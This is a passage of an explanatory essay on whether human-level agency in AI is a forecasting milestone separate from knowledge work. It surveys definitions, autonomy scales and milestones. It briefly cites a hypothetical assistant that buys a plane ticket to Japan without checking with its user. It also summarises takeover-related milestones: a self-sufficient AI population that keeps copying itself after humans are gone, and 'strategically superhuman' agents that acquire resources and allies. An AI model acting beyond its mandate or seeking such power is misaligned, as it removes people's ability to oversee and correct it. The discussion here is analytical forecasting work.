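# Human-level agency as a separate milestone in AI forecasting

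## What agency means and how it differs from intelligence

Agency is the ability to pursue ends in the world by choosing, starting and sustaining one's own actions. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to estimate when machines will match people at solving problems or doing jobs. When machines will match people at agency may be a separate question, as an example shows. A mathematician types an unsolved research problem into a language model, a program that has learned from text to produce text, and has a correct proof by the evening. Elsewhere, a payroll clerk notices that the firm's overtime figures disagree with its timesheets. Without being asked, the clerk works on the problem between other duties, traces it through two departments, tries a fix that fails at month-end, tries another, and consults the finance director before making a change that would cut some people's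 pay. The clerk stops seven weeks after starting, once two payrolls in a row are correct.

The proof required much harder thinking, but the model received a problem that someone else had found, stated and judged worth solving. The clerk showed agency by doing all of that alone and then persisting. Intelligence, in the narrow sense that distinguishes it from agency, is the ability to solve problems once someone has posed them.

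Knowledge work is work with information, done mainly at a computer, such as accounting, programming, legal drafting and most research. AI reaches the knowledge-work milestone when it can do most such jobs at least as well as the people who hold them. These jobs include both problems that are assigned and problems that someone has to notice, so it is not obvious whether AI would need human-level agency to reach the milestone.

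### Four components

The clerk needed four abilities over the seven weeks. Persistence is staying on a long task and recovering from errors, such as the failed repair. Initiative is noticing what needs doing and starting it without instruction. Goal stability is pursuing the same ends across time and situations. In week six the clerk was still trying to get people's pay right, rather than trying to make the discrepancy disappear from the report. Judgement is knowing when to act, stop, change course or ask, and the clerk used it in deciding to go to the finance director.

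This working division draws on several literatures, and no single author proposes it. Of its four parts, persistence and initiative have the strongest support. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, characterises agentic systems as persistent (they run for long periods and accumulate state and experience), autonomous (they decide when to act rather than only responding to requests), goal-directed, and operating in open environments, where nobody has supplied a complete model of the task. Sarkar (2026), in *The Tao of Agency*, takes initiative further by exploring "autotelic" agents, which would generate their own goals, whereas most AI systems are built on the assumption that a designer supplies them. The clerk falls somewhere in between, having chosen which problem to work on in service of the firm's existing aim of accurate pay, and the initiative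 that offices value rarely requires anyone to invent an ultimate goal.

Goal stability most resembles coherence, which *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes as how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next. The essay adds that more intelligence does not necessarily bring more coherence. If so, at least this component of agency will not automatically improve as models get better at solving problems.

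Judgement, meaning knowing when to stop and ask, has the weakest support as a separate component of agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning together with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Judgement is at most part of the fifth, planning together with self-monitoring. It is still worth treating separately because of the kind of failure that occurs without it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant whose user, who does not live in Japan, tells it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Such a system may have kept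 its goal and worked at it without a pause, but it did not recognise when to check with the user.

### Ability and permission

Autonomy is how much a system may do without human approval. It depends on how people deploy the system, whereas agency depends on what the system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of capability, and concludes that evaluators should measure the two separately. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, likewise warns against confusing agency with the freedom to act without full human supervision.

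Autonomy and agency can each exist without the other. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes factory robots as having autonomy but no agency, because they run for long stretches without an operator but act only inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them. Conversely, a clerk on probation whose every change needs a second signature has lost autonomy but none of their ability. A company can raise a system's autonomy in a minute by switching off its requests for approval, so the number of AI agents running unsupervised is stronger evidence about trust and cost than about agency.

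Authors use "autonomy" inconsistently. Foster uses "autonomous" to describe something a system does, while Chai and Railton use "autonomy" to mean exercising the other six capacities without outside control. Much of what such authors mean by the word belongs under initiative.

### What the main definitions include and leave out

No definition of an AI agent is widely accepted, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agents in use, acknowledges. Part of the reason is that philosophers and AI researchers use the word differently. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of both groups, Facal (2026) observes that AI research often describes agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and that the philosophical meaning is typically richer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a deliberately loose definition of "functional" agency,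 under which a system has agency if it generates actions, has some model of their outcomes, and adapts.

Writers on governance care about how much a person can hand over to a system, and for them agency comes in degrees. Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as how far a system can reach complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, while people supervise it only a little. They break it into four parts:

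- goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve;
- environmental complexity: how many domains, parties and tools are involved, and over how long a time;
- adaptability: how well the system copes with the unexpected;
- independent execution: how reliably it succeeds with little human intervention.

Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on any given task and from the generality of a system's capabilities, though gains in either may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent. Their example of goal complexity blurs this distinction by comparing a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law with one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. The first is more intelligent, but it need not do anything except answer. Their account also leaves out initiative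 almost entirely. It separates agenticness from self-motivation and generally assumes that humans define the goals, so a payroll clerk would get credit for completing tasks but not for initiating them.

Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination, and *The AI Agent Index* adopts the same four. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time or predictions that reach far ahead. They give the example of a literature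 review. A user with a search engine has to type queries, open papers, follow bibliographies and write up the results, while a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

This account draws on principal–agent theory, the branch of economics about people who delegate work to others who have their own information and incentives. The theory suits delegation well, but it overlooks goals that an agent sets for itself, because it assumes the goal always comes from the principal. Directness of impact also combines what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. If a human must approve each action, the score falls even though the system hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact.

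*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal criterion for deciding which things are agents. An agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper's example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were instead on the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse learned of the change, the two figures would swap and a mouse that wanted the cheese would start going left. Under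 this criterion, that change in policy makes the mouse an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it may produce its outcome just as reliably, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Under this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on as before if its heater were rewired to cool, although the thermostat and its designers taken together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. The training process counts as an agent because it adapts to a changed world, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen. Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters are typically frozen in use too, yet a model that reads in a tool's manual that a command now deletes files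 can change its plan immediately, which looks like adaptation if the criterion is read literally. The criterion does not measure how much agency a system has, since a mouse and a chief executive both pass. It also does not test whether a system starts things unasked or can keep going for seven weeks.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets a stricter condition, drawn from biology. An agent must define its own individuality, so that the boundary between it and its surroundings does not depend on an observer's choice. It must also be the source of its own activity (interactional asymmetry) and regulate that activity by norms. A system meets all three requirements if it adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Very simple cell-like systems qualify, but in their view robots usually do not, because a robot is called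 one thing on the grounds that its parts hold together mechanically, and is said to do well or badly according to its designer's purposes.

This definition is both too strict and too loose for forecasting. It would deny agency to a machine that ran a company for a year but did nothing to maintain itself, and grant it to a simple chemical system that pumps ions. Unlike the governance definitions, though, it considers whether success and failure matter to the system itself or only to its owner. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do can leave that question open, but anyone who claims that machines will be agents in the full philosophical sense has to answer it.

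In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung accommodates most of these ideas by replacing a single scale with an agency profile, which is a system's position on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (in its minimal form, setting oneself in motion), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). ChatGPT scores low on autonomy because it does nothing until prompted, whereas AI-controlled video game characters act continuously without a prompt. The other four dimensions all require some minimal goal-directedness, but the dimensions are otherwise conceptually independent.

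Dung argues that agency does not reduce to intelligence. Bacteria are minimal agents because they seek some states and avoid others, but they do not seem intelligent. Yet Dung also expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence in both animals and machines. Together, these claims suggest that some parts of agency may track intelligence closely and others hardly at all, so agency may not develop as a single thing, either alongside intelligence or behind it.

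Describing agency as a profile makes systems harder to compare. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. A machine that planned better than any person but never began anything unprompted would be neither above nor below human level, and no single date could mark when machines had matched humans. Researchers also disagree about which dimensions belong in the profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile consists of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so it includes breadth of capability, which Shavit and colleagues treat as separate from agenticness.

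### A measure of intelligence with agency built in

All these definitions at least allow the theorem-proving model and the payroll clerk to score differently on two separate counts. One of the best-known definitions of intelligence does not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew out what expert definitions of human intelligence had in common and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

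$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that signals how good the agent's situation is.
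- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

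The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so anyone who uses the measure has to approximate it, but it still ranks some systems clearly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very high $V$ in one fairly complex environment and low values everywhere else. Its universal intelligence is below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

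Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the reward an agent earns through its actions over time. One of their examples is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and gets the higher score for intelligence. Forgoing a small reward now for a larger one later would ordinarily count as agency, or at least as part of persistence, but the formula has no separate term for agency and counts it as intelligence. A system that could work out the best course of action in every environment, but acted on its conclusions only when asked, would collect little reward in most of them, so its score would be similar to that of a system that could not work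 out the answers at all.

Legg and Hutter considered whether an agent could be intelligent in the abstract with no objective to apply its intelligence to, or no desire to use it. They set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The theorem-proving model weakens that reply, since its intelligence is observable and very useful, and the user supplies the objective. A defender of the formula can correctly answer that a question-and-answer session is itself an environment, with reward for correct answers, and that the model scores well there. But in all the other environments in the sum, a lack of initiative would lower the model's score just as a lack of intelligence would, and nobody could tell from the score which was the cause.

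The formula also takes for granted some of what a theory of agency would have to explain. The agent and environment take turns, so the agent is always prompted for its next move. Its goal, in the narrow sense, is always to maximise reward. The agent must work out what brings reward, which resembles the noticing half of initiative. Because the goal is fixed, the formula leaves out where an agent's goals come from and whether they stay stable.

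Recent criticism has focused on a different issue. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to performance in decision making across many environments. Changing the weights to meet that objection would still leave intelligence and agency merged. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but anyone who adopts it rules out by definition a machine that is fully intelligent but has little agency. A forecaster who wants to find out whether such machines exist needs the narrower sense of intelligence.

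Chai and Railton give a different, causal reason for linking intelligence and agency. They argue that organisms learn by acting on expectations and finding them mistaken, so early organisms with a little agency could solve more problems, and intelligence and agency evolved together. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human-designed input. Their account is plausible as a history of animals but weaker as a guide to AI, because language models picked up much of their ability from text recording what other agents had already learned, and Chai and Railton note that humans still specify most of the goals of present AI systems.

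### Agency supplied from outside

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the model a goal, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back for the next step until some condition ends the run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how such scaffolding makes a model more agentic, and Shavit and colleagues link particular additions to the parts of agenticness they help, such as web browsing to adaptability and running code to independent execution. It is therefore unclear how far a test of such an agent measures the model's abilities rather than the scaffold's. If the loop restarts the model each time it stops, part of the agent's persistence comes from the loop.

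Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) base a distinction on this doubt in *Critique of Agent Model*. They argue that genuine agency requires a system to have internalised five structures, namely goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence resides in workflows that engineers have built around a model, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise within the system itself. Deng, posting the paper online, described the contrast as one between "external scaffolding" and "internal initiative". They hold that only agentive systems could operate in the open world with true autonomy. They also sketch a design for an agentive system that would break goals into sub-goals, revise its own identity, simulate the results of actions with a separately trained model of the world, and regulate and teach itself. The learning requirement alone is demanding, since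 the agent must update its own parameters from its experience in use, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Downes (2026).

Foster instead draws the line at a new ability, that of generating a course of action for a goal the system has only just received, with tools and in surroundings that nobody modelled for it. Many older programs, such as the controllers that keep clusters of servers in their intended state, run for years without supervision, but they execute a policy that a developer wrote in advance. A language model inside a loop can generate its own course of action, so Foster counts it as an agent, while under Xing and colleagues' definition it may be merely agentic.

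An obvious objection to the stricter view is that people have scaffolds too. The payroll clerk had a calendar, a month-end deadline and a director down the corridor, and might not have finished without them. An employer deciding whether to replace the clerk will care about what the model and its software achieve together, not which of them prompted the check on the second payroll. But the clerk could take the same habits to a different job, with different software and nobody to set it up. Engineers who build a payroll workflow put their own judgement about payroll into it, including when to stop and whom to ask, and the workflow fails in situations they did not foresee. How much the distinction that Xing and colleagues draw matters for forecasting therefore depends on how well scaffolds transfer between kinds of work. If general-purpose scaffolds need little rebuilding, it will make little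 practical difference whether agency resides in the model or the scaffold, but if each new kind of work needs its own scaffold, people are still supplying much of the agency.

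## What would count as human-level agency

"Human-level" agency means little unless we specify which humans we mean. A pensioner who keeps a house in order, a payroll clerk and the founder of an airline all choose, start and sustain their own actions, but a machine could match the pensioner while falling far short of the founder. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks, have the same problem. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine of them in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that set out the "Levels of AGI". They noted that one popular definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Their own levels compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, a "Competent" system for writing English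 does at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

Agency has no obvious comparison group. Almost every adult runs some part of their own life, but far fewer have carried a project through an organisation, and fewer still have built an organisation. Changing the group changes the human median that an AI must match, and therefore the forecast date. Even for cognitive skills, which psychologists have tested for a century, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing measures of AI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

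### Three reference people

Human-level agency could plausibly be judged against a typical adult running a household, a competent employee with a broad brief, or a founder building an organisation. A broad brief is responsibility for an area, such as keeping the payroll right, without a list of tasks.

| | Adult running a household | Employee with a broad brief | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Years of upkeep, mostly in jobs of minutes to days | Projects of weeks or months, carried through setbacks | Years of work through repeated failure |
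| Initiative | Notices nearly everything unprompted, on familiar ground | Finds and starts work within a remit that someone else set | Chooses the remit, then finds the money and people for it |
| Goal stability | Balances lasting aims, such as solvency and the care of children | Keeps the employer's aim in view as priorities and colleagues change | Holds to a purpose while changing the product and the plan |
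| Judgement | Knows when to call a plumber or a doctor | Knows what to settle alone and what to take to a manager | Knows when to abandon a plan, often with nobody senior to ask |

A household has no manager, so running one takes more initiative than many office jobs do, even though it looks like the lowest bar. Much of the work is also physical, and Morris and colleagues, like most people who define AGI, do not require physical skill, which leaves bills, bookings and planning. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra scored two predictions about work of this kind. By mid-August 2026, Cotra could not tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Every part of the job seemed within reach, but nobody had publicly shown an agent doing all of it. A wedding for 100 guests was far out of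 reach, and Cotra expected weak reliability and judgement to be the obstacles. This evidence is thin because it rests on a lack of public examples, not on a trial. Still, Cotra's assessment came the month after several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even the party task does not test initiative, because a parent has already noticed the birthday and asked for a party.

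Using a successful founder as the standard has the drawback that hardly anyone meets it. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues group this test with their Competent level, which is defined by the median skilled adult, but such a person would surely fail it. The result also depends on luck, starting capital, and whether banks and suppliers are willing to deal with a machine.

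An employee's job is easier to use as a standard because employers already recruit, supervise and appraise people for it, but the standard is still hard to meet. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that a job with 20 steps that must all go right needs 97% reliability at each step to succeed about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). People do such jobs constantly, partly because they catch their own mistakes. They also deal with suppliers, colleagues and officials who don't behave as specified. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes trials in which AI managers ran a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the nature of the gap between such "messy" work and clean, well-specified work as one of the four biggest unresolved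 questions in forecasting AGI.

### Scales of autonomy

Most published scales grade how much a machine does without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The levels of driving automation are its best-known descendant.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability. Their capability levels combine generality with performance: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The autonomy scale has six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant that acts only when a human invokes it, a collaborator, an expert that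 drives the work under human guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it, so a company could use an Expert-level system only as a tool without lowering its capability rating. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework with making the role of autonomy explicit.

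The division between capability and autonomy works well for autonomy but fits agency awkwardly. Knowing when to ask for help, which is part of judgement, counts as a capability. Morris and colleagues call it a prerequisite for generality, along with learning new skills. Initiative appears only on the autonomy scale, as a role that people give the system, and neither scale directly measures persistence or goal stability. Two systems could therefore both rate as Expert AGI even if only one ever started anything unasked. Morris and colleagues predict that full autonomy will probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but that prediction concerns when people could successfully deploy such a system.

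*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades the user's role instead:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads the work over long periods.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs a signature.
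5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

An agent needs more persistence as its user moves down this list, and at level 3 it needs good judgement about when to consult. A user's request starts every job, so the agent never needs to find its own work. At level 5 it has no way to ask for help. A reckless system that never checks with anyone can therefore rank above a payroll clerk who consults the finance director before cutting people's pay. This ranking is acceptable in a scale of permissions but would be a serious fault in a scale of agency.

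On other scales, knowing when to ask a person is a mark of greater autonomy. The top autonomy level in Morris and colleagues' framework implies an agent that knows when to consult humans. On Mirsky's six-level scale, a level 2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks, and a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person before things go wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to a group of AI agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. It rates them level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. "Level 3 autonomy" thus has a different meaning on each of three current scales, and only Mirsky's definition is mainly about judgement.

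A single component can also mix ability with permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates task persistence, which lets work pause and resume, from authority persistence, which means keeping credentials or permission to act after the original exchange has ended. If a firm cancels an agent's password overnight, the agent loses its authority but not its ability to resume the task. Judgement is easy to omit. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts existing measures of agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence, the consistency of memory, context and intent, comes close to goal stability, but knowing when to stop or ask has no heading of its own.

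### Milestones that remove the humans

Forecasters who study the automation of AI research have preferred tests that take people away and measure what happens to the work. Cotra's test, in Planned Obsolescence, concerns whichever AI company is in the lead. If the company fired all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks fell by less than 25%, AI would have fully automated AI research and development. Cotra calls the 25% arbitrary and has since named three points along the same line:

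- Adequacy: removing the humans no longer stops progress completely.
- Parity: removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- Supremacy: removing the humans would speed progress up.

Farming has not even reached adequacy, because yields would fall to zero without people. Without tractors and other machines, they would probably fall by well over 90%.

The staff who leave in this test include those who choose what to research, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and decide when to drop it, so the remaining AI systems need all four components of agency. Earlier in 2026, Cotra guessed that teams of agents on their own would get stuck and research would halt within weeks, even though individual agents could already run for a long time and direct others. But the test applies to a whole workforce, so a company could pass it without having any single system that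 an employer would trust to run a department. Cotra allows that tens of thousands of agents writing dreadful code might still slowly advance the field over years, and numbers could also make up for weak judgement in each agent at the higher thresholds.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a narrower milestone, the automated coder. If deployed today with 5% of an AI company's computing power, it would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders working without AI. The definition covers persistence and whatever judgement coding requires. It deliberately omits "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, which the project assigns to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, likewise covered implementing experiments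 but not thinking of them or setting priorities. In both cases, forecasters who wanted a precise target left out much of initiative.

The same model includes a far broader milestone, the top-human-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. How much agency that implies depends on how much those jobs require. Because these definitions imagine a system "dropped into the present day", they concern what it could do if people used it, whether or not anyone has.

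In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which covers far more than research or remote jobs. The population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, and it qualifies if the systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The systems would have to persist through generations of hardware and take the initiative on everything from mining quartz to preparing for geomagnetic storms. They would also need goals stable enough to keep them maintaining the population, and the judgement to stop or change course without being able to ask a person. This goes well beyond what any of the three reference people can do, since none of them could survive without other people's farms and power stations.

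### Milestones defined by power

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about catastrophic risk, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent needs at least three abilities:

- predicting people and groups accurately;
- persuading, delegating and building coalitions;
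- planning and acquiring resources over years while adjusting to events.

Strategically human-level agents, on the natural reading, would match people at strategy, and the essay holds that existential risk from AI does not begin before such agents exist. Its examples are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, so the human standard is at least that of a founder. Their work involves all four components on a large scale, although asking for help becomes winning allies.

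The criterion also depends on what the agent owns. A reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, would be no threat however well it reasoned. The author replied that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on that scale. Another reader noticed that the threshold would rise as people gained better AI. Both features suit an essay about who could take control of the world, but they make the milestone a poor measure of agency, because a system could reach it by receiving a large sum of money.

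Keep the Future Human reinterprets AGI as autonomous general intelligence. Aguirre's milestone is a single system that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In 2025, only humans had all three. Aguirre treats autonomy largely as an ability, made up of planning, agency, originality, self-direction and awareness of oneself and one's situation. Agency here means the narrower skill of acting towards goals on the basis of plans. Self-direction means developing one's own goals, which goes beyond the initiative an employer wants. Aguirre put the chance that self-direction would need wholly new research at 15%, compared with 5% each for planning and agency. The milestone has no numerical threshold, and "high" again leaves open which person a system should be compared with.

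### One system, many verdicts

Suppose a company releases a system called Tern. When given a written assignment for work at a computer, Tern does it better than 90% of the skilled people who do such work. It learns new skills, works on an assignment for months, recovers from its errors, sticks to the stated aim and asks when an instruction is unclear. But Tern only starts work that someone has assigned. If told to "look after the payroll", it runs the payroll and then waits for another instruction. It will also finish a project that clearly no longer serves a purpose. A leading AI company runs thousands of copies cheaply and lets them work alone unless they meet an obstacle.

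| Milestone | Verdict on Tern | Could the verdict change with no change in Tern's ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, capability | Passes as Expert AGI | No |
| Levels of AGI, autonomy | Consultant (level 2 of 5), because it acts only when invoked | Yes, downwards, if people use it only as a tool |
| Five user roles | Approver (level 4 of 5) | Yes, by adding or removing approvals |
| Automated coder | Passes, because others can set the direction | No |
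| Removing all technical staff | Fails once the assignments run out | Partly, since it depends on how the company has organised its work |
| Automating 95% of remote jobs | Unclear until someone knows how many need initiative | No |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Fails | Not on its own, though passing would require robots and factories |
| Strategically human-level agent | Fails, because it seeks no allies or resources | Not on its own, though passing would require resources |
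| Autonomous general intelligence | Passes on intelligence and generality, fails on self-direction | No |

Tern ranks near the top of one autonomy scale and below the middle of another. It passes a milestone for replacing coders, although the company using it still depends on its researchers to make progress. Tern would immediately drop on the five-role scale if the company required someone to sign off on every action. Giving it robots and ten billion dollars would not help it notice that overtime and timesheets disagree.

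A forecaster has to know which milestones depend on permission as well as ability, because the two change for different reasons. Training and computing power drive ability, while permission also depends on law, insurance, price and trust. Two people might each give a 30% chance that AI will run most company departments by a certain year. One thinks the ability is 60% likely by then, with a 50% chance that companies will use it if it exists. The other thinks the ability is only 30% likely but that companies would use it at once. Their forecasts are the same, but the first person thinks human-level agency is twice as likely by that year as the second does.

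In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defends combining capability with deployment in the case of the self-sufficient population. She argues that AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate themselves once they can, so anyone who expects a long delay has a real disagreement about the future that the forecast should reveal. That is a good reason to include deployment when asking whether AI could take over the world, but not when measuring whether agency trails knowledge work. The knowledge-work milestone concerns what AI can do, so if the agency milestone also required companies to deploy it, their hesitation would look like a gap in ability.

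The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than any piece of evidence. Cotra estimates in Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. According to a summary of a Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and a self-sufficient AI population a 2.5% chance, as of January that year.

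### The working definition

The employee is the most useful reference person for comparing agency with knowledge work, since both milestones then refer to people in ordinary jobs. Machines could still reach the two milestones at different times, because many computer jobs have a narrower scope. However, an employee pursues an employer's aims, so a machine could meet this standard without choosing an ultimate purpose or building an institution. People who worry about a takeover will still need to compare machines with a founder or a statesman.

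From here on, an AI system has human-level agency if it matches a competent employee with a broad brief on all four components, over months, with an employee's normal level of supervision. "Competent" means about the median of people in such jobs. Because all four components are required, the milestone has a single date, when the last component arrives. Tern would fall short on initiative and on knowing when to stop. A period of months is longer than most published thresholds. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), for instance, requires seven consecutive days of self-improvement at one level and sets a condition on projects of at least 30 days at the next, whereas the payroll problem alone took seven weeks.

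Under normal supervision, a manager sets aims, answers questions and reviews results, but does not assign each task or check each step. The system and the employee have the same permissions, so a difference in their performance reflects ability. A scaffold counts as part of the system if nobody has to rebuild it for each new job.

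## The view that agency arrives after knowledge work

Language models can answer quantum physics questions that most office workers can't, yet most office workers still have their jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2026) partly attributes this to AI's lack of agency. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks AI is already, in a sense, "smart" enough to do them. He thinks it still falls short because it is "confused, unagentic", has a poor grasp of its own situation and tends to hallucinate.

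On this account, intelligence came first and agency is trailing behind it. It doesn't follow that agency will also trail behind knowledge work.

### A gate or a later milestone

Alexander's diagnosis implies that AI can't do most jobs, and so can't reach the knowledge-work milestone, until it becomes more agentic. If so, the agency and knowledge-work milestones would arrive close together. There could still be some gap, since many office jobs are narrower than the broad brief that defines human-level agency, but nothing in the diagnosis suggests a long one.

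Agency is a later milestone only if AI can do knowledge work without it. That could happen if managers divide the work into tasks, assign them to AI and check the results. Imagine a payroll department in which a manager finds the problems and assigns work to nine other people. If a model can do everything those nine do, the manager can run the department alone, and nine of the ten jobs disappear even though the model doesn't find problems or decide when to stop. In *A Bear Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis (2025) describes a modest form of this among programmers. A senior developer with AI models can do the work of a senior developer with a team of juniors, which reduces the demand for juniors even if no model can do a whole job.

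The two versions lead people to interpret the same news differently. If companies replaced half their clerks with AI next year, someone who thinks such work requires agency would conclude that AI had acquired a good deal of it. Someone who expects AI to take over supervised work before it gains agency would conclude only that the clerks' tasks had been easy to assign and check.

### Why agency might lag

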